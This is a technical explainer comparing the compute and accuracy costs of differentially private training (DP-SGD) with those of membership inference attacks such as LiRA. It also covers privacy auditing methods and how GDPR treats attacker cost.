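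Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, since most steps don't use the record at all. If a step would satisfy DP with a certain ε when applied to the whole dataset, applying it to a random share *q* of the records gives

ε′ = log(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and a 1% chance of selection, ε′ is 0.017. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives 17. A standard theorem about repeated private computations lowers the total to about 2.9 but slightly increases δ, and modern privacy accounting methods lower the total further.

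Many programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, because fixed-size batches are faster to process. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* that the accountant's figure assumes independent sampling, and that the true guarantee can be much weaker without it.

### Where the time goes

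Ordinary training needs only the average gradient for a batch, which GPUs compute efficiently in a few large matrix operations. DP-SGD needs the gradient of each example, so it loses much of this efficiency. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues timed each part of the work on an A100 GPU, processing the same number of examples at a time with both methods. For DP-SGD they used Opacus, a widely used PyTorch library.

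| Part of the work | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass (making predictions) | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Backward pass (calculating gradients) | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and adding up | None | 27 ms |
| Updating the parameters | 38 ms | 100 ms |

The total rises from 283 to 909 milliseconds. The backward pass accounts for more than four fifths of the increase, while clipping itself takes little time.

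Memory limits also slow training. For a vision transformer (an image network) with 87 million parameters, one example's gradient takes up about 350 megabytes. A 40-gigabyte A100 could process 268 images at once in ordinary training but only 35 with Opacus. DP-SGD works best with batches of thousands of examples, so the computer has to split each batch into small pieces, add up their clipped gradients and apply the noise at the end. The batches of 25,000 in these experiments took more than 700 pieces instead of about 93, and small pieces leave part of the processor idle.

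Ghost clipping avoids storing each example's gradient separately. In a simple fully connected layer, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, so its length is the product of their lengths. Ghost clipping uses these lengths to weight each example's loss, so that a second backward pass directly produces the sum of the clipped gradients. The method raised the number of images that fit in memory from 35 to 257 and roughly halved the extra computation, without changing the privacy guarantee.

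### Why measured slowdowns differ so much

Published slowdowns from differentially private training range from almost nothing to more than tenfold. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from scratch. One pass over the data took 10.6 seconds with SGD and 90.6 seconds with DP-SGD. Fine-tuning a pre-trained vision transformer took 389 seconds per pass with SGD and 571 seconds with DP-SGD. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA and measured an overhead of 4% to 9%. In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) present a library for JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, and compare it with Opacus on models of about 1 million to 100 million parameters.

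| Model and software | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Small Wide ResNet from scratch, Opacus | 8.5 times | Bao and Bindschaedler |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned, Opacus | 1.5 times | Bao and Bindschaedler |
| Vision transformers, all parameters fine-tuned, Opacus | 2.6 to 3.2 times | Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues |
| ResNets, all parameters fine-tuned, Opacus | 4 to 8 times | Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues |
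| GPT-2 with LoRA | 1.04 to 1.09 times | Chua and colleagues |
| Convolutional networks, Opacus | 5.6 to 10.5 times | JAX-Privacy developers |
| Convolutional networks, JAX-Privacy | 2.0 to 2.4 times | JAX-Privacy developers |
| Transformers, JAX-Privacy | 1.3 to 1.6 times | JAX-Privacy developers |
| State-space models, JAX-Privacy | 1.0 to 1.2 times | JAX-Privacy developers |

The number of parameters being trained explains part of the range. LoRA trains few parameters, so the separate gradients are small and take little extra work to calculate. Convolutional networks, including ResNets, slow down more than transformers, and Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that making a ResNet wider reduced speed much more than making it deeper. Software matters about as much as the number of trained parameters or the type of network. On the same medium-sized convolutional network and the same graphics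 card, DP-SGD was 10.5 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch with Opacus, but only 2.1 times slower in JAX with JAX-Privacy.

The two figures for vision transformers differ by a factor of about two, although both groups used Opacus on an A100. The groups may have used different versions of Opacus or processed different numbers of images at a time.

An owner can also save time by training only part of the network. In tests by Bao and Bindschaedler, fine-tuning only the first and last layers with DP-SGD took less than half as long as fine-tuning the whole network without differential privacy.

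### Larger batches and more tuning

Besides slowing each pass over the data, DP requires other extra computation to reach good accuracy. DP-SGD adds its noise once per batch. After division by the batch size *B*, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of σ*C*/*B*, so doubling the batch halves it. A larger batch also uses each record more often, which weakens the guarantee unless the owner raises σ or trains for fewer steps, but larger batches are usually still worthwhile. Bao and Bindschaedler reran 11 recent methods for private training and found that large batches combined with high σ consistently worked well.

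Another effective technique is to average the gradients of several altered copies of each picture before clipping. Every record still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. With ε = 8, this raised the small Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 77.8%, but training took 11 times as long as plain DP-SGD and 94 times as long as ordinary training. For the 200 passes that Bao and Bindschaedler used, this means about 35 minutes for ordinary training, 5 hours for plain DP-SGD and 55 hours with the altered copies. If an undefended owner would also make 200 passes, training the most accurate of these private models is equivalent to 94 ordinary training runs of the target model, more than a third of the compute LiRA needs with 256 shadow models.

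Tuning multiplies these times, because settings that suit ordinary training rarely suit DP-SGD and the owner has to choose σ and *C* as well as the usual learning rate and batch size. The owner can save computation by testing settings with small batches, then predicting how they will perform with large ones. Tuning on private data also leaks information, because the choice of setting depends on the records. Strictly, the owner should include every trial run in the privacy accounting, which leaves less of the privacy budget for the final model.

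The random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, also affects accuracy. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network 500 times with ε = 4 and different seeds, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. But an owner can't train many models and publish the best one without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee assumes that nobody has selected the noise.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

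The table shows that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε varies even more than the timings. Random guessing would give 10%. The third row gives De and colleagues' 2022 results, as Rao and colleagues list them.

| Set-up | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch (Du and colleagues) | 90.4% | Not tested | 32.1% | Not tested |
| Small Wide ResNet from scratch (Bao and Bindschaedler) | 77.6% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
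| Larger Wide ResNet from scratch, carefully tuned (De and colleagues) | Over 95% | 56.4% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer, fine-tuned (Bao and Bindschaedler) | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The result in the first row reflects the set-up more than DP. Du and colleagues used DP-SGD to test their attack, not to find the best private model. They trained on only 10,000 pictures, where De and colleagues could use 50,000, and a single record is harder to hide in a smaller dataset. They also set *C* to 10, while Bao and Bindschaedler used 1. Since the noise is proportional to *C*, a limit well above the length of most gradients adds noise without any benefit. Even with careful tuning, though, the best private model trained from scratch at ε = 4 has an error rate more than five times that of an ordinary model.

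Pre-training on public pictures almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, because a network that needs to learn little from the private data can tolerate noisy gradients. Training fewer parameters can also help. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while *C* limits each example's gradient to the same length regardless of that number. On Caltech 256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, privately fine-tuning a whole vision transformer gave an accuracy of 30.6%, while privately fine-tuning only its last layer gave 80.7%.

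But CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for transfer learning. On ISIC 2018, a collection of skin-lesion images, the private fine-tuning methods that Bao and Bindschaedler tried reached at most 72.5%, compared with 90.6% without privacy. Medical images are the kind of data an owner would most want to protect. The privacy guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning records.

Rao and colleagues report a much smaller drop in accuracy for models trained from scratch, with 83.0% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4. Their method protects only the pictures and treats the labels as public. It replaces each predicted set of class probabilities with a random one before calculating the loss, and doesn't clip gradients. They assume in their proof that the rest of the training step uses only these randomised probabilities. But calculating the parameter updates also requires the network's internal responses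 to the original picture, which aren't randomised. The claimed guarantee therefore doesn't seem to follow, and the accuracy figures shouldn't count as evidence that DP now reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Why a large epsilon can still stop known attacks

Du and colleagues ran their imitative attack against the ResNet-50 at several noise levels. The table gives the non-adaptive results at an FPR of 0.1%.

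| Training | ε | Test accuracy | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.4% | 3.42% |
| Clipping without noise | Infinite | 81.5% | 1.57% |
| σ = 0.2 | Over 1,000 | 49.8% | 0.32% |
| σ = 0.5 | 31 | 37.6% | 0.15% |
| σ = 1.0 | 4 | 32.1% | 0.12% |

Clipping alone halved the share of members the attack found. Training with an ε above 1,000 reduced that share by 90%, although the formal limit at that level is too weak to rule out a perfect attack. At ε = 4, the attack found about 12 of 10,000 members, compared with 10 for random flagging and a formal limit of about 550.

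Part of the protection comes from the damage to the model, since a network that learns less from its training data also leaks less about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the DP-SGD models that Aerni and colleagues tested was 91% accurate, and most of its canaries still went undetected. Clipping probably helps most with mislabelled and unusual records, which tend to produce long gradients and are also the easiest to identify with LiRA.

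The accountant's ε is also calculated for a far stronger attacker than any real one. The standard analysis assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update during training, and it allows for a record whose gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step. Someone who queries the finished model sees much less. *JAX-Privacy* adds that some accounting methods give loose bounds and measured leakage is often far below what the theoretical ε allows.

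However, the owner can't rely on that difference. An ε of 1,000 gives no reason to expect that the next attack will fail, and the protection can disappear suddenly, as it did when Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for slightly higher accuracy. Two models with the same ε can also leak different amounts in practice, depending on their training settings.

### What the attacker pays

Shadow models should match the target's training recipe, so an attacker who faces a DP-trained target has to train them with DP-SGD too. None of these studies measured how much compute this takes, but the timings above give an estimate. If DP-SGD makes training 8.5 times as slow, training 256 shadow models takes as much compute as about 2,200 training runs without DP. If the owner also averages gradients over altered copies of each example, the figure rises to about 24,000. The attacker still needs 256 times as much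 compute as the owner, since the owner's training slows down by the same factor. With LoRA, DP adds less than a tenth to the compute either side needs.

An attacker could save time by training ordinary shadow models instead, but these would usually fit their training records more closely than the target does, which would put the "with" curves in the wrong place. Imitative models might avoid some of the overhead because they learn from the target's outputs. In the adaptive setting with σ = 0.2, the imitative attack found 0.34% of members, compared with 3.61% for the undefended model, and LiRA found 0.17%, compared with 2.60%.

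The attacker also gains less from the extra compute. DP-SGD's noise makes the outcome of each training run more random, which widens both bell curves relative to the distance between them, and training more shadow models can't change that.

### Private language models

All of these drawbacks are more serious for large models. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how an owner should divide a fixed amount of computation among model size, batch size and training steps. The researchers trained versions of BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to build a table that works like a formula, predicting the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

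Under DP, the best model for a given amount of computation is usually at most a tenth the size of the best model trained without it. Each extra parameter increases the computation needed to process every example, and the owner does better to use that computation for larger batches, which reduce the noise. Well-chosen configurations needed 5 to 100 times less computation than the baselines for similar privacy and accuracy. Beyond a certain point, more computation barely helps unless the owner also has more data or accepts a larger ε. Ordinary scaling laws, which assume unlimited data, do not include this limit.

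Google applied this work to VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, and pre-trained it entirely with DP-SGD, with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips.

The large batch size was essential. With σ = 0.61 and a billion parameters, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 4% of *C*. With batches of 500 sequences and the same σ, it would be about 39 times *C*, far longer than the gradient, whose length can't exceed *C*.

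The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, 13 times as many as OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. This is about 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the formula used earlier for pre-training. It would cost about $1.4 million at the speed and rental price assumed there, not counting any slowdown from per-example gradients.

Despite all this computation, VaultGemma performs well below a recent non-private model of the same size. The table gives scores on easy science questions, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, and a trivia quiz.

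| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as models trained without DP roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe, so DP explains only part of its gap with Gemma 3. The gap is largest on trivia, perhaps because an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, and DP limits what a model can learn from any one of them.

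In return, the model seems not to have memorised its training text. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some. This tests for copying, a much cruder form of leakage than membership. For membership, ε = 2 limits any attack to a TPR of about 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%. That limit is low enough to matter, because Banaei and colleagues, using an almost ideal comparison model, found 2.9% of the documents that an ordinary billion-parameter model had trained on once.

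### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and the training data could contain up to seven copies of the same document, each treated as a separate record. The simplest rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the number of records, so seven copies would have an ε of 14, which rules out almost no attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. Tighter rules exist for DP-SGD, but protection still weakens with every copy.

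The same problem arises when one person contributes many records. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on emails from the energy company Enron, where the median sender wrote 2 emails and one wrote 5,049. A guarantee for each email would leave the sender of 5,049 almost unprotected. The model owner can instead protect all of a person's records together, either by capping the number of records per person and adding enough noise to hide them all, or by averaging each person's gradients and clipping the average.

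Chua and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 with LoRA. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the capping method and up to 10 emails per person, perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a collection of book summaries, where they protected whole books, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8 and 27.3 at ε = 1. These figures may make DP look somewhat better than it is, because they calculated ε as if examples were sampled independently but trained on the data in shuffled order.

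## What it costs a defender to measure leakage

A strict differential privacy (DP) guarantee limits leakage without any test. Owners who trained without DP, or with an ε too large to rule out a successful attack, have to measure leakage, usually by attacking their own model. To find out what LiRA would reveal, they need the equivalent of about 256 training runs of the target model, just as an attacker would, and they have to repeat them whenever the recipe or the data changes.

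### Counting rare false positives

An audit can take more computation than the attack, because the owner also has to measure how often the attack is wrong. At an FPR of 0.001%, an attack produces an average of one false positive per 100,000 non-members. In a test of that size, the owner would by chance see none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.001%, they would need to test about 300,000 non-members and find no false positives. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures, and a clinic would have even more trouble finding enough comparable patients.

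Thresholds are unstable for the same reason. Jebreel and Sánchez found that in one set of 256 regularised CIFAR-10 models, the threshold for an FPR of 0.001% typically differed from the median by 27%, compared with 7.5% for an FPR of 0.1%.

The owner can get more judgments on non-members by using each shadow model in turn as the target. With 25,000 non-members per model, 256 models give 6.4 million judgments and 64 expected false positives at an FPR of 0.001%, without any extra training. But this measures the average leakage of a training recipe, not that of the one model the owner will release.

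Measuring the most exposed record takes far more models, since each model gives only one judgment about it. To expect one false positive at an FPR of 0.1%, a defender needs 1,000 models trained without the record, or 2,000 in total if half are trained on it. At 0.001%, the total is 200,000. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, 78 times as many as LiRA normally uses, and could expect about ten false positives per picture at 0.1%. An attacker can skip this work, because an attack can succeed even if nobody measures its error rate.

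*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* suggests a less demanding measure for individual records, an AUC calculated from the two fitted bell curves:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the "with" and "without" curves, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For the earlier dog photograph, with means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the AUC is 0.98. Calculating the AUC this way takes far fewer models than counting rare errors, but it has the usual weaknesses of an AUC.

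### What the owner knows

The owner has the exact training recipe and a list of the members. The list lets them count correct and incorrect flags directly and set the threshold on the target's own scores. They can also add test records before training, and save checkpoints and log the loss on every example during training. These advantages don't reduce the number of shadow models LiRA needs, but they make other kinds of audit possible.

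### Auditing within one training run

Audits of differentially private training used to require hundreds of runs, with and without a test record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many test records:

1. The owner prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training set.
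2. The owner trains the model once.
3. The owner scores each canary, for example by how much its loss fell between the untrained and the finished model.
4. The owner guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The owner counts the correct guesses and calculates how large ε must be to explain them.

If training satisfies DP with a given ε and a negligible δ, each guess is correct with probability at most

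e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

A defender can measure leakage by flipping a coin for each of a set of test records, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data, and then guessing from the trained model which ones were included. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy, the expected accuracy of these guesses is at most 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that, because the coin flips are independent, many canaries in one training run can provide nearly as much evidence as the same number of separate runs.

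Suppose the owner makes 100 guesses and 95 are correct. If the training procedure had ε = 2.2, the owner would do at least that well only about 5% of the time, so the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2. The number of guesses limits how much leakage the audit can detect. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, and 1,000 out of 1,000 would show that it is at least 5.8. The audit also can't measure an FPR of 0.1% directly with 1,000 canaries, since only about 500 of them are non-members.

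Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The proven upper limit on ε was 4, and the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The owner therefore needs no extra training run if they release the model that contains the canaries, and one extra run if they don't.

That result assumes the auditor sees every intermediate version of the model and can insert artificial gradients. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge weakens the stated 95% confidence.

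An audit of this kind gives only a lower limit on ε. A high result proves that the training procedure leaks, but a low one may just mean that the canaries or the scores were poor. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the limit can fall short of the true ε however carefully the auditor chooses the settings, even for a procedure that only adds normally distributed noise to a number.

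*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) applies quantile regression to learn more from the single run when the audit uses only the finished model. It also describes a variant in which the owner groups the canaries into sets, trains on one from each set and then guesses which one was used in each set. All these audits measure leakage about the canaries, but the owner's real records may be more or less exposed.

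### Ranking real records from their training losses

In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) use losses logged during training to find exposed records among the real data. A typical picture's loss drops early and stays low, but an unusual picture's loss may stay high for most of the run, until the model memorises it. The method records each picture's loss after every pass over the data and calculates the interquartile range of those values, the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. Pictures with the widest range rank as the most exposed.

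Logging the losses takes almost no time. On an A100, one pass took 20.86 seconds without logging and 21.08 seconds with it. If the owner alters the training pictures and has to compute the losses on the originals separately, a pass takes 24.84 seconds, so the audit adds about a fifth to the target model's training time.

Pollock and colleagues compared the ranking with the results of LiRA with 256 shadow models, which flagged 2,435 of the target's 25,000 training pictures at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA had flagged 92% of the 250 highest-ranked pictures and 76% of the top 1,250. Those in the top 1,250 made up 39% of all the pictures it flagged. When pictures were ranked by final loss instead, LiRA had flagged only 21% of the top 250.

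The next table shows how much training shadow models improves the owner's ranking. It gives the share of top-ranked CIFAR-10 pictures that LiRA, RMIA or Attack-R flagged using their full sets of shadow models.

| Ranking method | Shadow models | Top 1% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0 | 11% | 5% |
| Range of training losses | 0 | 93% | 77% |
| RMIA | 2 | 96% | 80% |
| LiRA | 16 | 99% | 92% |
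| LiRA | 64 | 100% | 99% |

The training losses therefore rank records nearly as well as two shadow models do. However, they provide no threshold for deciding how many records are at risk, because there is always a top 1%, even if the model leaks almost nothing. All the models in these tests classified more than 99% of their training pictures correctly, so the ranking may be less accurate for well-regularised models.

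### Flagged records change between audits

Removing or otherwise protecting the most exposed records only makes sense if another audit would identify roughly the same ones. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this with the 12 repetitions of their regularised CIFAR-10 experiment, which took 3,072 training runs in all. They flagged a picture if LiRA correctly detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. They also ranked all 50,000 pictures by the difference between each picture's typical likelihood ratio in models trained with it and in models trained without it.

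| Set of pictures | Average size | Shared by two repetitions | Shared by all 12 | In at least one of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% FPR | 1,548 | 954 | 367 | 4,833 |
| Top 3% of the ranking | 1,500 | 1,123 | 540 | 2,887 |
| Flagged at 0.1% FPR | 6,347 | 4,239 | 2,748 | 18,132 |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 5,000 | 4,157 | 2,633 | 7,851 |

Two repetitions agreed on about 62% of the pictures flagged at the stricter FPR, compared with 75% of a similar number taken from the top of the ranking. The difference grew as Jebreel and Sánchez combined more repetitions, because a single unusually confident model can push a picture over the threshold. Even when they counted a picture only if LiRA detected it in at least five models with no false alarms, all 12 repetitions shared only 55 of the 1,738 pictures that appeared in any of them.

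About 70% of the pictures that missed the top 1% in a given repetition, but reached it in others, were still in the top 3% that time. An owner can therefore make a single audit more dependable by also protecting the records ranked just below the most exposed. Repeating the audit also helps, but each repetition takes another 256 training runs.

The instability also affects how to read the ranking by Pollock and colleagues, which predicts LiRA's results on the model that produced the losses. If the owner retrains with a different random seed, some other records may be exposed.

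### Different attacks flag different records

In the 12 repetitions, both the targets and the shadow models changed. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the target fixed and rebuilt only the attacks, so any disagreement had to come from the attacks. They tested seven attacks, six of which involve random choices. For those six, even at a lenient FPR of 10%, two versions of the same attack had in common, on average, less than 40% of the records that either found. At an FPR of 0.1%, repeated versions of most attacks agreed on fewer than 10 of the 15,000 members. Most of the variation came from how the attacker divided the data among the shadow models.

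Different attacks overlapped even less, so Wang and colleagues recommend combining them. The table gives the computing time on an Nvidia L40S GPU and the results for one version of each attack on CIFAR-10. The loss-trajectory attack distils copies of the target and a shadow model, then compares how the loss on a record changes during distillation.

| Attack | Shadow models | GPU minutes | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
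|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 20 | 580 | 0.5% |
| Attack-R | 20 | 540 | 1.0% |
| Loss trajectory | 1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Difficulty calibration | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |

LiRA and Attack-R can share their shadow models, so running all four attacks takes about 602 minutes, only 4% longer than LiRA alone. The gap between LiRA and the faster attacks may be overstated, because the times work out to 27 minutes per shadow model for LiRA but no more than 5 for difficulty calibration.

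Wang and colleagues then built several versions of each attack. The combined attack flagged a record if every version of at least one attack flagged it. With six versions of each, this found 5.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, five times as many as the best single attack, and took about 60 GPU hours. Three versions of each performed about as well in half the time. Flagging a record whenever any version of any attack did so found only 2.5%, because the false positives also added up.

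These results don't show that combining attacks is better than running one attack with more shadow models. Six versions of LiRA use 120 shadow models in total, so one LiRA attack with 120 would be a fairer comparison. Pollock and colleagues, who used many more shadow models, saw much less disagreement between attacks. LiRA flagged about 93% of all the pictures that LiRA, RMIA or Attack-R flagged at an FPR of 0.1%. Much of the disagreement that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore come from weak attacks. When an attack finds only 0.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, random flagging would account for about a fifth of its correct flags.

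### Errors in low-cost evaluations

Audits can also produce consistently wrong results. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* describes two common causes, both of which can make a model appear to leak more than it does.

One is drawing every training set from the same limited pool. If each model trains on half of the pool, any two models share many records, so their outputs vary less than those of models trained on fresh data. For a training set of *n* records from a pool of *P*, the variance due to sampling shrinks by a factor of about

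1 − *n*/*P*

Using half of the pool halves the variance, so the "with" and "without" curves look 1.41 times as far apart relative to their spread. If the true distance is one standard deviation, an attack at an FPR of 0.1% should detect the record 1.8% of the time, but the audit would report a detection rate of up to 4.7%.

The owner can correct for this without training more models by dividing the measured variance by the same factor and rescaling the targets' scores to match. This can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from random starting parameters, not from the pool. On census data, the simple correction made the leakage look too low. A more accurate version separates the two sources of variation, but needs shadow models from pools of two different sizes. Both corrections are better suited to estimating leakage to an outside attacker than to one who has the owner's whole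 pool, because the smaller variance is accurate for an attacker who knows which records the owner drew from.

The other error comes from pooling the scores of all records and applying one threshold. An overall FPR of 0.1% is then an average, and the rate for one person's record may be many times the rate for another's. The pooled result still describes an attacker who cares only about the total number of wrong flags, but it can mislead an owner about individual risk or which of two defences is more private.

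To fix this, the owner subtracts the mean of each record's "without" curve from that record's scores and divides by the curve's standard deviation, so that the same threshold gives every record about the same FPR. At an FPR of 1%, this correction brought the average TPR across records, measured with 64 shadow models, close to a reference value from 4,096 models. The uncorrected average was too high.

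## Whether a high attack cost protects the people in the data

An audit can show how much a well-funded attacker could learn from a model, but not whether anyone would pay for such an attack. Some researchers argue that the best attacks are too expensive to be a realistic threat. European data protection law also takes an attacker's costs into account.

### Attack and defence in the same unit

The table gives the main costs as multiples of one training run of the target model. The attack figures cover the attacker's preparation. The defence figures cover training one version of the model, including the run that an undefended model would also need.

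| Method | Target training runs | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | |
| Loss threshold | 0 | Any classifier |
| RMIA, small budget | 4 | CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues |
| Imitative attack | About 12 | CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues |
| LiRA with shared parameters (SHAPOOL) | About 16 | CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues |
| LiRA | 256 | CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues |
| **Defences** | | |
| Regularisation | About 1 | Estimate; some recipes need more passes over the data |
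| DP-SGD with LoRA | 1.04 to 1.09 | GPT-2, Chua and colleagues |
| DP-SGD, fine-tuning | 1.5 | Vision transformer, Bao and Bindschaedler |
| DP-SGD, from scratch | 8.5 | Small Wide ResNet, Bao and Bindschaedler |
| The same, with altered copies of each picture | 94 | Small Wide ResNet, Bao and Bindschaedler |

The figures for LiRA and the imitative attack are directly comparable, because Du and colleagues ran both on the same hardware, network and data. The last two rows are also comparable, because they describe the same network. The shadow models would need DP-SGD too, which raises LiRA's computation to the equivalent of about 2,200 ordinary runs, so it would be wrong to divide 256 by 8.5 and conclude that attacking takes 30 times as much computation as defending.

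The comparison also depends on how often the owner releases a new version. Training from scratch with DP-SGD adds the compute of 7.5 training runs to each release. After 34 releases, the extra compute reaches 255 runs, about the same as one LiRA attack. If the recipe and the population stay the same, a non-adaptive attacker can use one set of 256 shadow models against all 34 versions.

Model owners have reason to regularise their models anyway, so they need to consider the attacker's budget mainly when deciding whether to also add differential privacy.

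### The case that cost protects

Jebreel and colleagues make this case in their critical review of 13 well-known attacks on classifiers. They argue that an attack is disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target, because the attacker's effort would then equal or exceed the owner's. Affordability is one of five conditions that they say an attack must meet to be a genuine threat:

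1. The training data must make a sensitive disclosure possible. They must cover a whole population, and records that match what the attacker knows must not differ in the secret detail. It must also be plausible for the attacker to have that knowledge.
2. The target must not be overfitted. Its accuracy on training data may be at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
3. The target must be good enough to deploy, with test accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
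4. The attack must be reliable. It has to find some members at a false positive rate near zero, with at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members.
5. The attack must be affordable.

The last condition uses their cost grades. A low-cost attack uses no extra models, applies a simple rule and makes at most 100 queries per record. One extra model makes an attack moderate-cost. An attack is high-cost if it uses two or more extra models or if its decision rule is a deep neural network.

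By this scale, 8 of the 13 attacks are high-cost, 3 are moderate and 2 are low. Jebreel and colleagues also checked 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset, and only 16 gave reliable results. Of the 37 pairings with enough information to judge overfitting, 10 used a target that wasn't overfitted. Of the 50 with a reported test accuracy, 12 used a competitive target. No pairing met all of conditions 2 to 5.

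They conclude that the accuracy lost to differential privacy is not justified, since even a 1% drop can have serious consequences in healthcare. They advise model owners to check first whether the training data could expose anyone. If it could, they recommend preventing overfitting and changing the risky data, for example by training on a random sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. They also suggest that regulators consider relaxing their requirements.

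### How much the five conditions prove

Two of the conditions concern the target rather than the attack. An attack tested only on a weak classifier fails the third condition, even though nobody knows how it would perform against a better one. Missing information also counts against an attack, because a pairing can't meet a condition that nobody can check.

Later measurements on CIFAR-10 fill part of this gap. The best published accuracy in the review is 99.5%, so a competitive model needs about 94.5%. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer trained regularised classifiers that reached 94.1%, less than half a point short. The shared-variance version of LiRA was reliable against them, passing the 95% precision requirement. Against the team's transfer-learning models, which were 97.0% accurate, its precision fell to 83.5%. This supports the claim that good training makes attacks unreliable,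 but it is unrelated to what the attacks cost.

The first condition rests on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, a flagged record might match someone else who shares the details the attacker knows. If the data cover everyone, membership is already known. This argument is good when the attacker knows someone's age and postcode and hopes to infer a diagnosis. It is weaker when the attacker holds the complete record, as in the membership game, because few people share the same 600 shopping habits.

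The paradox also does not remove the danger when membership is itself the secret. If a clinic treats only HIV patients, learning that someone is in its training set reveals their diagnosis, even though its records cover a small part of the population. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a group can violate privacy. They also report that the US standards agency NIST and the UK's data protection regulator regard membership inference as a possible breach of training-data confidentiality.

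### What European law asks

Jebreel and colleagues link their affordability condition to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, a person counts as identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. Cost, time and available technology all affect which means are reasonably likely. A model could therefore fall outside the law if nobody would pay to attack it.

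The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the owner used. The opinion mentions that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios.

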